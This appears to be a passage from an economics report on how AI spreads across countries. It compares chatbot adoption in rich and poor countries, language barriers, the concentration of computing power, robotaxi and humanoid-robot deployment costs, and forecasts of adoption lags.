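Most of the widening in the gap came from the Global North's higher starting level. Between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, use grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the Global South. If both had grown by 26%, the gap would still have widened by 2.5 percentage points, compared with the actual 2.8. Microsoft's statement that adoption is growing more than twice as fast in the North also refers to percentage points. In the first quarter of 2026, adoption rose by 2.8 points in the North and 1.3 in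 the South, but relative to their starting levels, it grew by 11% and 9%.

In the latest quarter the gap widened again while the ratio fell slightly, though rounding could explain the fall. The gap in percentage points is the better measure of how many more people use AI in rich countries, while the ratio is better for judging whether poorer countries are catching up. Poorer countries have not been catching up so far.

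AI use in the Global South lags the Global North by about two years. Microsoft reports that use worldwide grew by 35% between October 2024 and the end of 2025. If use in the North grew at that rate, about 18% of its working-age people used AI in October 2024, and it probably passed the South's latest level of 16.2% in mid-2024. Dividing the current gap by the North's 5.9-point growth over the past year also gives about two years. This is short compared with the lags for robots or machine tools, but it could not have been much longer, because ChatGPT was only three and a half years old at the time.

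### Countries that break the pattern

Averages for such large groups hide big differences between countries. In the second quarter of 2026, 73.3% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI, compared with 13.4% in Thailand, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The United States ranked 21st, with 33.0%, although American companies make most of the leading products.

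Bulgarian firms are far less likely than Finnish ones to pay for cloud services, but according to Microsoft, 27.3% of working-age people in each country used generative AI in late 2025. In Jordan, a much poorer country, the share was 27.0%. A person can start using a free chatbot without an employer's budget or an IT department, so a country whose firms are slow to buy software may still have many AI users. Microsoft's measure doesn't show how much those people use AI at work.

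### Why other measures show larger gaps

Other measures give a much less equal picture. The AI company Anthropic publishes an index of how much each country uses its chatbot, Claude. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, calculated it from a million conversations:

index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of the world's working-age population

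An index of 1 means that a country uses Claude as much as expected for its population. Israel had the highest index, at 7.0. The table compares these results with Microsoft's and with ChatGPT visits.

| Measure | What it counts | Places compared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, second quarter of 2026 | People who used any of the covered products | Global North and South | 1.8 |
| Claude index, 2025 | Conversations per working-age person | United States (3.62) and India (0.27) | 13 |
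| Claude index, 2025 | Conversations per working-age person | United States (3.62) and Nigeria (0.20) | 18 |
| ChatGPT visits, May 2025 | Visits per internet user | High-income and low-income countries | About 50 |

The difference is partly due to which countries are compared. Low-income countries are only a small part of the Global South, and its average depends much more on China and India.

The measures also differ in whether they count users or how much people use AI. Suppose 30% of internet users in a rich country visit a chatbot 20 times a month, while 3% of those in a poor country visit four times. The rich country has ten times the share of users but 50 times as many visits per internet user. The figure for ChatGPT also leaves out people who are offline. Internet use is about three times as common in high-income countries as in low-income ones, so the gap in visits per inhabitant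 in this example would be about 150-fold.

Usage figures for a single product depend on where that product is popular or available. Relative to population, France used Claude about half as much as the United States in 2025, but Microsoft found that the share of people using any generative AI was about 55% higher in France. Microsoft's measure covers 19 services, including Chinese, Russian and Korean ones. This matters because the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia in 2025. Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's success to being free and to reaching places where American services face restrictions, and estimates that its use in Africa is two to four times as high as in other regions.

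Microsoft's figures have weaknesses too. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. In countries where most people go online by phone, the estimates probably depend more on Microsoft's adjustments, because Windows runs mainly on computers. The figures also count someone who asked one question in three months the same as someone who uses AI all day.

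Microsoft's estimate of how many Americans use generative AI may also be too low. For the first half of 2025 it was 26.3% of working-age Americans, counting use at work and elsewhere. Appel and colleagues cite a 2025 Gallup survey in which 40% of American employees said they used AI at work. Just over 70% of working-age Americans have jobs, so those employees alone would make up about 29% of the age group, though some may have been counting other kinds of AI.

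The difference is larger worldwide. Microsoft's 18.8% is about a billion people, while the World Bank's *Making AI work*, a blog post from June 2026, puts monthly users at over 3 billion. The higher total could come from counting the same person once for each service they use, or from including AI features built into other apps. Comparing one source's figures over time is therefore safer than comparing figures from different sources.

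### Use by firms

In the World Bank's 2026 business surveys, about one in five small firms across six developing economies used chatbots. That is slightly higher than Microsoft's figure of 16.2% for people in the Global South, but a firm with ten workers counts as a user even if only one of them has opened a chatbot. If every firm had ten workers and each adopting firm had only one user, just 2% of workers would be users. Surveys of formal businesses also miss the self-employed and most very small workplaces.

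The wording of the question can matter even more. In Nguyen's IMF study, only 0.25% of firms mentioned AI when they described improvements to their production. The two results cover different countries and years, but that seems unlikely to explain an 80-fold gap. Many managers who use a chatbot to write letters would not call that an improvement in production. The survey with a direct question about chatbots is the better guide to whether firms have them. Nguyen's figure may be closer to the share of firms that have changed how they produce something.

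Cirera and colleagues found a similar pattern with older software. Firms often had an advanced tool but did most of their work with a simpler one. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills and management among the limits on AI adoption. Most of these also limited the spread of earlier software. It recommends that countries where these limits are severe use cheap tools designed for specific tasks and adapted to local languages.

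### Internet access, income and office work

Microsoft compares AI use with what people need before they can use it. The last row of the table is calculated from its figures.

| First quarter of 2026 | Global North | Global South | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.1 |
| People with internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% | 1.4 |
| People with basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 1.5 |
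| People who use generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.8 |
| AI users as a share of people online | 31% | 23% | 1.3 |

Among people who are online, those in the Global North are only 1.3 times as likely to use AI as those in the Global South. By this calculation, differences in internet access account for about half of the gap in AI use. The calculation is rough because the internet figures cover people of all ages and come from earlier years. Microsoft also uses internet access to estimate AI use, so some of the relationship between them is built in.

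Internet access still limits how far AI can spread. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimated that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. That is more than the number of people offline, so the estimate presumably includes some who are online but lack the skills.

A country's income is a good predictor of how much it uses Claude. Appel and colleagues found that a country with 1% more income per working-age person uses Claude about 0.7% more, so ten times the income goes with about five times the use. The estimate covers only countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample, which leaves out many of the poorest.

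The kind of work people do may explain much of this. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, calculated how much of each country's work current AI could speed up. They took an existing score for each occupation and averaged the scores, giving more weight to occupations that employ more people:

national exposure = sum of (workers in each occupation × that occupation's score) / all workers

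Exposure ranged from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. White-collar workers (managers, professionals, technicians and clerks) make up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique, where 73% of workers are in agriculture. The white-collar share alone explains 91% of the variation in exposure among the 141 countries, while national income explains 77%.

Murugan and colleagues then compared exposure with actual use. A country with 0.10 more exposure had about 12 times as much Claude use per person and about 20 percentage points more AI users on Microsoft's measure. Exposure explained 77% of the variation in Claude use and 61% in Microsoft's figures. It also closely matched OpenAI's ranking of countries by ChatGPT messages per person. But exposure added almost nothing once they included income and the white-collar share, so a forecaster can use those two simpler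 statistics instead.

This suggests that chatbots are more like robots than phones, because their usefulness depends more on the work people do. Almost anyone has a use for a phone call, whereas robots go mainly to countries with car and electronics factories, and chatbots are most useful to people who write, calculate or look things up. A farmer with a smartphone may have access to the same AI as an accountant but far less paid work for it to do. However, Murugan and colleagues treat an occupation as the same everywhere. If a clerk in Mozambique keeps records on paper, the score overstates how much AI can help. Their data also leave out China.

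### Languages with little text online

AI models learn from text, most of which is in a few languages. Nearly half of web content is in English, although only about 5% of people are native English speakers. Models therefore perform worse in languages with little text online, which researchers call low-resource languages.

In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) estimated how much having a low-resource dominant language reduces a country's AI use, using Microsoft's data for 147 countries. In 2025, the average share of people using AI was 9.9% in countries where a low-resource language dominated and 21.3% elsewhere. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, less than a fifth of the original.

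Misra and colleagues describe this as a roughly 20% lower share of users. They estimate that 12.1% of people in these countries would use AI without the language disadvantage, compared with the actual 10%. By that estimate, the disadvantage lowers the share by 17%, and removing it would raise the share by 21%, with a plausible range of 4% to 38%. Three other statistical methods gave gaps of 1.7 to 2.3 percentage points, but in two of them the uncertainty range just included zero.

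Another weakness is that some countries are mislabeled. Nigeria and Kenya count as high-resource because of English, although many people there speak it poorly or not at all. Indonesia counts as low-resource, although Indonesian is in the paper's middle group. Labeling countries like Nigeria and Kenya as high-resource probably makes the estimate too low, because it puts people who face a language barrier into the comparison group.

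Some people avoid the problem by using English. Daepp and Slaughter found that conversations in Asia and Africa in 2024 were in English far more often than one would expect from the number of English speakers there. Only people who know English can do this, and they tend to be better educated.

AI use in South Korea rose quickly as models got better at Korean. GPT-3.5, OpenAI's best free model at the time, scored 16 out of 100 on the Korean university entrance exam. GPT-4o scored 75, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 100. The share of Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later, according to Microsoft and IT之家. The government was also promoting AI over the same period, and a craze for AI-generated pictures in the style of a Japanese animation studio had brought in many new users. Korean has far more text online than most African languages, so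 models may take longer to improve as much in those languages. Misra and colleagues found that the language gap did not change significantly from 2024 to 2025.

### Whether low wages hold back AI

None of these studies directly tests whether wages affect AI adoption. Murugan and colleagues used wage data only for a different version of their exposure measure, not to predict adoption. National income is a poor substitute for wages because richer countries also have better internet access and more office jobs. A better test would follow AI use by similar firms after a rise in the minimum wage, as economists have done for robots, although few minimum-wage workers have jobs that a chatbot can do.

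In theory, low wages should hardly delay the use of a free chatbot, since saving even a minute of cheap labour is worth something. But a subscription, like cloud software, has to save many more hours of work to pay for itself where wages are low. Suppliers can reduce that barrier by charging less in poorer countries, as OpenAI did in India in 2025 with a plan costing less than US$5 a month. Robot makers have less room to cut prices because each robot costs a lot to build.

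Wages could matter more for AI agents, which do long tasks on their own and use much more computing power than a short chat. Suppose an agent uses US$5 of computing to do a task that takes a person an hour. At the factory wages used earlier, US$36 and US$2.10 an hour, the agent saves an American employer US$31 but costs a Philippine employer US$2.90 more than the worker would. If the Philippine worker needs three hours, the wages come to US$6.30 and the agent is cheaper there too.

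Two findings on how people use AI conflict with the idea that cheap labour makes people reluctant to automate work. Daepp and Slaughter found that users in poorer countries had a larger share of their conversations about paid work, and a much larger share about schoolwork, while users in richer countries talked more about leisure. Appel and colleagues found that in countries that use Claude less, which are mostly poorer, users more often handed Claude a whole task instead of working through the task with it. This held after they adjusted for differences in the kinds of task.

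Both findings are about people who had already chosen to use AI. In a poor country, a disproportionate number of them are probably students or programmers working for foreign clients. Coding makes up more than half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. The findings are therefore weak evidence about the clerks and small employers who have not started using it.

### Computing power in a few countries

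Most of the computers that run AI are in very few countries. In 2025, researchers at Oxford University counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI. The same year, the research group Epoch AI compiled a list of large AI clusters and estimated that the United States had about three quarters of their computing power and China about 15%. The list covered only a minority of the world's clusters, so the exact shares are uncertain.

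Countries other than the United States mostly use AI by renting equipment from abroad, as they do with cloud software. Some of them have still overtaken the United States in the share of people who use it. Microsoft concludes from the American figures that leading in infrastructure and model development does not guarantee wide use. A country has little reason to put off adopting chatbots until it has built its own data centres.

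A chatbot is only slightly slower when its server is far away. Virginia, which has one of the world's largest groups of data centres, is about 12,000 km from Nairobi, so a message takes at least 120 milliseconds to travel there and back. If the model takes five seconds to write its answer, the journey adds just over 2%. Delays matter more in spoken conversation, where people usually reply within a fraction of a second. For most users in poor countries, a weak local signal probably causes longer delays than the distance to the server.

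Dependence on foreign servers is riskier for access than for speed. A government or a company can cut off a whole country, which a seller of machine tools cannot do once the machines are in the factory. DeepSeek's large market shares in Russia, Belarus and Cuba suggest that people switch suppliers when American services are restricted, but they can do so only while another supplier exists. Providers also decide who gets computing power when it is scarce. If they favour the customers who pay most, users in poor countries could have the same chatbots as everyone else but fall further behind in how much they can do with them.

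## Driverless taxis and AI-controlled robots

People in Nairobi can use a chatbot that runs in Virginia. To offer them driverless taxis, a company has to ship cars to Nairobi, map the streets, get permission from the authorities, and pay people to charge, clean and repair the fleet. Copying the driving software costs almost nothing, but each car can make only a limited number of trips. WeRide's driverless taxis in China average 21 trips a day each, according to the company's quarterly results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). At that rate, a million trips a day would take about 48,000 cars. The world had about 8,000 driverless taxis in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026).

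Driverless taxis are therefore more like industrial robots than like chatbots. Somebody has to buy each one, and it replaces paid drivers. If low wages delay the adoption of machines, they should also delay the adoption of driverless taxis.

Robotaxis still need some human labour, including remote staff who help cars that get stuck. Waymo, the largest American operator, told a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of these staff work in the Philippines. Companies can thus make automation cheaper in rich countries by hiring support staff in poor countries, where wages are lower.

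### Where the services run

Alphabet's Waymo opened the first fully driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020, according to Human Progress. Claims Journal's *Driverless Future Gains Momentum With Global Robotaxi Deployments* (2025) reports that Baidu got permits in August 2022 to charge for rides without a safety driver in the Chinese cities of Wuhan and Chongqing. WeRide and Uber began driverless rides in Abu Dhabi in late 2025, according to TechSpot. The adoption lag behind the United States was therefore about two years for China and five for the United Arab Emirates.

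The table shows where companies carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The American fleet estimate comes from *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). The figures for Pony.ai, another Chinese operator, come from *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (Pony AI, 2026).

| Country | Income group | First driverless service | Latest figures, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | Phoenix, 2020 | Waymo: 4,000–4,500 cars in 15 metropolitan areas, over 500,000 trips a week |
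| China | Upper-middle (2025 list) | Wuhan and Chongqing, 2022 | Pony.ai: 2,768 cars, including a few abroad; WeRide: about 1,700; Baidu: no fleet figure |
| United Arab Emirates | High | Abu Dhabi, 2025 | WeRide: most of its 600 or so cars in the Middle East |
| Croatia | High | Zagreb, September 2026, invited passengers only | Pony.ai: a few thousand trips since April, at first with staff on board |

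Baidu doubled its driverless fleet in Dubai in the third quarter of 2026, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). Baidu says it is present in 30 cities, but these include cities where it is still testing, such as London and Hong Kong. WeRide also runs robotaxis in Singapore and the canton of Zurich, and plans to open in Madrid by the end of 2026, according to *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026* (Monika, 2026).

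None of these companies lists a driverless service in a low-income or lower-middle-income country. The ten countries that Herger names in Waymo's expansion plans are all high-income. Of the Chinese companies, Pony.ai has signed a memorandum to explore a service in Kazakhstan, and Baidu reportedly has plans for Turkey. Both countries are upper-middle-income.

The United Arab Emirates probably has more robotaxis per person than the United States. If nearly all of WeRide's Middle Eastern cars are there, it has about 55 per million people, compared with about 12 in the United States. China has about three per million, not counting Baidu's. The United States had already passed that level by May 2025, when Waymo alone had about 1,500 cars, or more than four per million people, so China's usage lag is one to two years. That is much shorter than its nine-year lag in industrial robots, though robotaxis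 are a much newer technology.

### Drivers' pay and the price of a car

Becker, Becker and colleagues (2020) predicted in *Impact of vehicle automation and electric propulsion on production costs* that driverless vehicles would cut transport costs most in high-income countries and much less in poorer ones. They studied 17 cities and reasoned that labour makes up less of the cost of a taxi or bus ride where wages are low. They used the sensor prices they expected from mass production, because sensors were still far too expensive at the time.

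A rough calculation with today's vehicles gives a similar result. According to the IEA, Waymo's cars now cost about US$70,000 and Baidu can build its RT6 for under US$30,000. The drivers' pay in the table is a round assumption, and the Lilongwe figure is the US$2,000 a year from the earlier robot example. In the calculation, each car replaces two drivers and loses 20% of its value a year, and the operator borrows at 5% in the United States and China and at 20% in Malawi.

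| | American city | Chinese city | Lilongwe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the car | US$70,000 | US$30,000 | US$30,000 |
| Yearly cost of the car | US$17,500 | US$7,500 | US$12,000 |
| Yearly pay of two drivers | US$80,000 | US$24,000 | US$4,000 |
| Cost of the car relative to drivers' pay | 22% | 31% | 300% |

In this example, Chinese drivers earn less than a third as much as American drivers, but the robotaxi is almost as attractive in China because the car is much cheaper there. If Chinese operators had to pay US$70,000 per car, the last figure for China would be 73%.

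The table overstates the extra cost of a robotaxi, because an ordinary taxi needs a car too. If an ordinary car costs US$10,000 in Lilongwe, the robotaxi costs an extra US$8,000 a year and saves US$4,000 in wages. It would break even if the price difference between the two cars fell from US$20,000 to US$10,000.

The table also leaves out some large costs, including maintenance, control centres and research. The IEA reports that a robotaxi ride is still more expensive than an ordinary one in the United States and China, although on the table's numbers it should already be far cheaper in both. 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026), a Chinese business report, reports that Pony.ai's cars make a profit in Guangzhou and Shenzhen only if you exclude the costs of research, opening new cities and expanding abroad. WeRide spent 1.45 times its revenue on research and development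 in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026). Investors are therefore paying for part of today's fleets in the hope of future savings.

Some passengers also choose a driverless car even though it costs more. In 2025 Waymo overtook Lyft to become the second most used ride-hailing service in San Francisco. Fewer people in a poor city could afford the higher fare, so low incomes could hold back robotaxis there regardless of what drivers are paid.

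### Why China started early

China does not fit a simple version of the wage argument. Becker and colleagues list survey figures, now more than a decade old, in which median household income was higher in Chile and Brazil than in China. Chile is still richer per person than China, but none of the operators above lists a service in Chile.

One reason is that China makes the cars and has a large electric car industry. According to the IEA, a steep fall in Chinese prices for lidars, which measure distance with lasers, helped make Baidu's car cheaper. Pony.ai cut the cost of its self-driving equipment by 70% with its latest generation. The consultancy BCG estimates that the cost of robotaxis could fall to 80 US cents per kilometre in the United States and 40 in China. In the lag formula, a cheaper machine lowers the deployment wedge and can offset the effect of low wages.

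Government support is another likely reason. S&P Global (2025) reports that rules have been simplified and that city governments set aside zones for robotaxis and provide digital infrastructure. Within China, the first services opened where local authorities allowed them rather than where drivers' pay was highest. Baidu's first permits to charge for fully driverless rides were for Wuhan and Chongqing, although pay is higher in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen.

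The Gulf is a less obvious exception. The United Arab Emirates is rich, but most of its taxi drivers are migrants from South Asia who earn far less than the country's average income, so high labour costs are a weak explanation for its early start. Its government wanted the technology and let foreign companies bring it in.

Rules can also keep robotaxis out of American cities where wages are high. Vital City's *Where's Waymo?* reports that New York, Massachusetts and New Jersey still require a human operator behind the wheel. Waymo tested eight cars in New York City with safety drivers, but its permits expired in March 2026.

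Road conditions seem to have less effect on which country comes first. Wuhan and Guangzhou are crowded and rainy, but both had driverless services before most American cities did. Conditions may matter more within the United States, where Phoenix has wide, dry roads and Waymo opened to the public in snowier Denver only in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

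The best evidence for the wage argument is where Chinese companies expand. Pony.ai says it is concentrating on European markets with high fares, such as London and Manchester. WeRide earns more than 90% of its robotaxi revenue abroad, although only about a quarter of its robotaxis are in the Middle East, its main foreign market. That implies roughly 25 times as much revenue per car abroad as at home. Fares alone can't explain that gap, and WeRide's foreign revenue probably includes sales of vehicles and technology, since local partners pay for the cars abroad. Still, a company with a limited number of cars and engineers has a strong reason to send them to rich cities first.

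Drivers' pay may thus determine which markets are worth entering, and the order in which they open depends on when permission is granted. Cities in low-income countries usually lack high fares and may also lack a regulator, mapped streets and repair shops.

Safety could give poorer countries a reason to adopt robotaxis even where drivers' wages are low. Insuring a Pony.ai robotaxi now costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025. Poorer countries also have more road deaths per person. But no operator has a long record there, so nobody knows whether the cars would be as safe as they are in Phoenix or Guangzhou.

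### Freeway bans and recalls

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

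Waymo had already paused freeway rides across the country after similar incidents in May, and began restoring them in late July. It also recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026).

Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, according to company figures reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so its past record may not describe the current cars. He also thinks the public will expect robotaxis to be many times safer than human drivers.

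The freeway pause shows how robotaxis could spread differently from machine tools. When a machine tool broke down, only one factory had to stop, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so a fault found in California also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A serious crash in one country could likewise lead regulators elsewhere to suspend a service or delay its approval.

Robotaxi use in cities has kept growing despite the setback. Waymo completed 1.53 million trips in California in September, its busiest month there, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But nearly half of the miles its cars now drive in the state are without a passenger. A robotaxi costs almost as much to own whether or not it is carrying anybody, so empty miles raise the cost of each paid trip.

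### Robots that run on AI models

A conventional factory robot normally repeats movements that an engineer has programmed. An AI model can work out a robot's movements from camera images and a written or spoken instruction, which makes it easier to switch one machine between jobs. In March 2025 Google DeepMind demonstrated its Gemini Robotics model on a two-armed robot that folded paper and packed a snack into a resealable bag. Factories also need to know how often such a robot fails, which a demonstration does not show. If a robot handled 100 parts an hour, even a 5% failure rate would mean five mistakes an hour that somebody had to fix.

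Early commercial users of humanoid robots are mostly in the United States and China. The American company Agility Robotics has had robots moving plastic crates in a warehouse in Georgia since 2024. Another American company, Figure, put its robots to work at a BMW factory in South Carolina in 2025, and UBTech supplies humanoids to Chinese car factories. Conventional robots are already common in these places.

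Prices of humanoid robots have fallen quickly, but they are hard to compare. Goldman Sachs estimated in early 2024 that a humanoid cost between US$30,000 and US$150,000 to make, about 40% less than a year earlier. The Chinese company Unitree began selling its G1 for US$16,000 in May 2024 and the smaller R1 for US$5,900 in July 2025. The R1 can do less, so the two prices are not directly comparable. The basic versions of both lack hands that can grip, which limits their use in factories.

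AI models could also reduce installation costs, which in a conventional system exceed the price of the robot. A robot that could learn a new job from instructions would need less engineering and less special equipment. That would help most in countries where engineers are scarce.

How much work the robot does matters as much as its price. In the earlier example, a US$250,000 conventional system took 30 years to pay for itself in the Philippines. A US$16,000 humanoid that replaced two workers there would pay for itself in less than two years, not counting the cost of power and repairs. If it did only half of one worker's job, it would take nearly eight years, and it might wear out before then.

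## Forecasting AI deployment from the historical record

Chatbots reached nearly every country within days, but it is less clear how long poorer countries will take to use AI as much as rich ones do, or when AI-controlled machines will reach them. Past adoption lags offer a starting point, but the forecast depends heavily on which past technologies it includes.

### Extending the trend

WIPO fitted a straight line to the logarithm of its adoption lags:

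ln(lag) = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

For a technology invented in 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, the formula gives a lag of about 8 years in a typical country (a logarithm of 2.11). WIPO also fitted separate lines for older and newer inventions and for advanced and developing economies. The table shows each line extended to 2022.

| Inventions used to fit the line | All countries | Advanced economies | Developing economies |
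|---|---|---|---|
| All years | 8.2 years | 10.0 years | 8.0 years |
| Before 1990 | 10.9 years | 11.6 years | 11.9 years |
| After 1990 | 1.6 years | 1.0 years | 1.7 years |

The forecasts for all countries differ so much because the lines have different slopes. On the line for all years, a technology invented 62 years later than another has half the lag. On the line for inventions after 1990, the lag halves every 12 years.

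In the first row, developing economies get AI two years before advanced ones because the two lines cross at about 1980. This result is a reason to distrust that forecast. The lines for inventions before 1990 have the same flaw, but they don't cross until about 2027.

The line for inventions after 1990 puts the two groups in a more plausible order, but it is based only on mobile network coverage. For advanced economies, the standard error of the slope is half the slope. The regression also leaves out 8 of the 98 estimates for these networks, probably because a lag of zero or less has no logarithm, which would mean it excludes the fastest adopters.

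To test how well the trend line for inventions before 1990 would have predicted the spread of newer technologies, the table compares it with WIPO's estimates for the three mobile networks. The table also includes three energy technologies, but WIPO used them to fit the line, so they show only how well the line fits its own data.

| Technology | Year of invention | Lag according to the line | WIPO's estimate |
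|---|---|---|---|
| 2G | 1991 | 14.5 years | 8 years |
| 3G | 2001 | 13.3 years | 7 years |
| 4G | 2009 | 12.3 years | 2 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 20.5 years | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 17.2 years | 37 years |
| Wind power | 1978 | 16.4 years | 23 years |

The line gives lags nearly twice as long as the estimates for 2G and 3G, and six times as long as the estimate for 4G. Its lags for the energy technologies are too short, although the estimate for electric cars is too high because the data start late. A forecaster in 1990 would have learned more from the kind of equipment a technology needed than from its date of invention.

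The trend is even less useful for forecasting how much countries will use AI. If we extend WIPO's lines for use intensity to 2022, developing economies would use a new technology 29% as intensively as advanced economies based on the line for inventions before 1990, 51% based on the line for all years and 151% based on the line for inventions after 1990. The 151% figure again comes from network coverage.

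### How fast the cost of AI work falls

Another approach is to use the lag formula for labour-replacing machines, which divides the logarithm of a poorer country's cost disadvantage by λ, the rate at which machine costs fall. If unit labour cost there is a fifth of the rich-country level and machines cost the same to run in both places, that logarithm is 1.61. The one-fifth figure is an assumption, since Latham-Proença gives no estimate of the gap.

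Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, λ is 2.56 and low wages delay adoption by less than eight months. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites a slower estimate, that the quality-adjusted cost of AI models fell by about 80% in two years, or 55% a year. The two estimates presumably adjust for quality in different ways.

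The table shows how the lag changes with the fall in costs and with unit labour cost in the poorer country.

| Yearly fall in cost | Lag if unit labour cost is half the rich-country level | Lag if it is a fifth | Lag if it is a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% (13-fold) | 3 months | under 8 months | 11 months |
| 55% | 10 months | 2 years | 3 years |
| 20% | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| 5% | 14 years | 31 years | 45 years |

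The first two rows apply to work where almost all of the cost is the AI model's output, such as translating a letter. The last row is closer to the post-war record for American equipment. A 20% yearly fall might fit a machine whose electronics improve quickly, or a software project that still needs a lot of engineering.

Most business uses of AI involve several costs, which fall at different speeds. Someone has to connect the model to the firm's records, check its work and provide the hardware. Checking is less of an obstacle in poor countries because local staff can do it at local wages, while imported equipment and foreign engineers cost about as much there as in rich countries.

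Suppose the cost of doing a task with an AI system has just fallen to US$36, which is what the labour costs in a rich country. In a poorer country, the labour costs US$7.20. Part of the system's cost is model output, which gets 13 times cheaper every year, and the rest is equipment and engineering, which get cheaper more slowly. The table shows how much longer the system takes to break even in the poorer country.

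| Equipment and engineering as a share of the system's initial cost | Lag if they get 20% cheaper a year | Lag if they get 5% cheaper a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 years | 0.6 years |
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.8 years |
| 20% | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 30% | 1.9 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 18 years |
| 100% | 7 years | 31 years |

In the last column, the lag jumps once equipment and engineering make up more than a fifth of the cost. At 30%, they alone cost US$10.80, so the system would be more expensive than local workers even if model output were free. A forecast for a given use of AI therefore depends more on the buyer's other costs than on how fast models get cheaper.

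Buyers may also want better models instead of cheaper ones. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, OECD, 2025) compares the cost of running a standard set of difficult tests on different models. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 69% at a cost of more than €900, while cheaper models scored 52% for as little as €20. A firm whose customers expect the best model misses most of the savings available to a firm that can use a weaker one.

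One objection to forecasts based on past technologies is that AI could speed up its own adoption. Unlike a tractor, an AI model can write the code that connects it to a firm's records or guide a technician through an installation. The effect could be large. In the last column of the table, reducing equipment and engineering from 30% to 20% of the cost shortens the lag from eight years to 18 months.

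AI advice does not build power lines or lower interest rates. Latham-Proença considers whether very high returns from AI would lead to earlier adoption. He expects this where a lack of incentives holds firms back, but much less where they lack power, skills or foreign currency. Manufacturers with a limited supply of machines may also sell to high-wage markets first.

### What published forecasts expect

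The World Bank is the most optimistic. Its *World Development Report 2026* puts the lag between high-income and lower-income countries at about 80 years for the steam engine, 40 for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. Another halving would make the lag ten years for AI, and the Bank argues that AI is spreading even faster. More than 70% of ChatGPT's traffic came from the United States at launch, but within six months middle-income countries accounted for half.

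These comparisons use different measures. The lag for steam is counted from first use in rich countries to wide adoption in poorer ones, while ChatGPT's early traffic mostly comes from people trying it. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries.

In announcing its report, the World Bank (2026) said that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Its reasoning is that AI can supply expertise that would take generations to train, for example where there are too few doctors. The Bank estimates that AI could make 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7% in high-income ones. The claim is about what AI could achieve if governments close gaps in electricity, internet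 access, skills and institutions, and is not a forecast of when firms will adopt it.

Chaar and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They expect firms' systematic use of AI to rise significantly within ten years only in countries at the technological frontier. In low-income countries, only 47% of people have electricity, and 59% have no formal schooling, whereas almost all chatbot users have some. A US$20 monthly subscription costs about 25% of average income there and 10% in lower-middle-income countries. These countries' main advantage is a younger workforce, which by the paper's rough calculation would raise AI adoption by only 5–10%.

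Chaar and colleagues also doubt that poor countries can leapfrog to AI, because they think it resembles advanced automation more than mobile phones. In a World Bank survey, firms widely adopted mobile phones even where few had landlines, but advanced automation did not spread in the same way among firms without computers and internet access. This evidence is indirect because it compares small firms with large ones, not poor countries with rich ones, and the paper's automation figures cover only the food industry. AI might still let some firms skip a step. A shopkeeper could photograph a handwritten stock list and have an AI model keep the records, without learning to use a spreadsheet. The shopkeeper would still need a phone, electricity and an internet connection.

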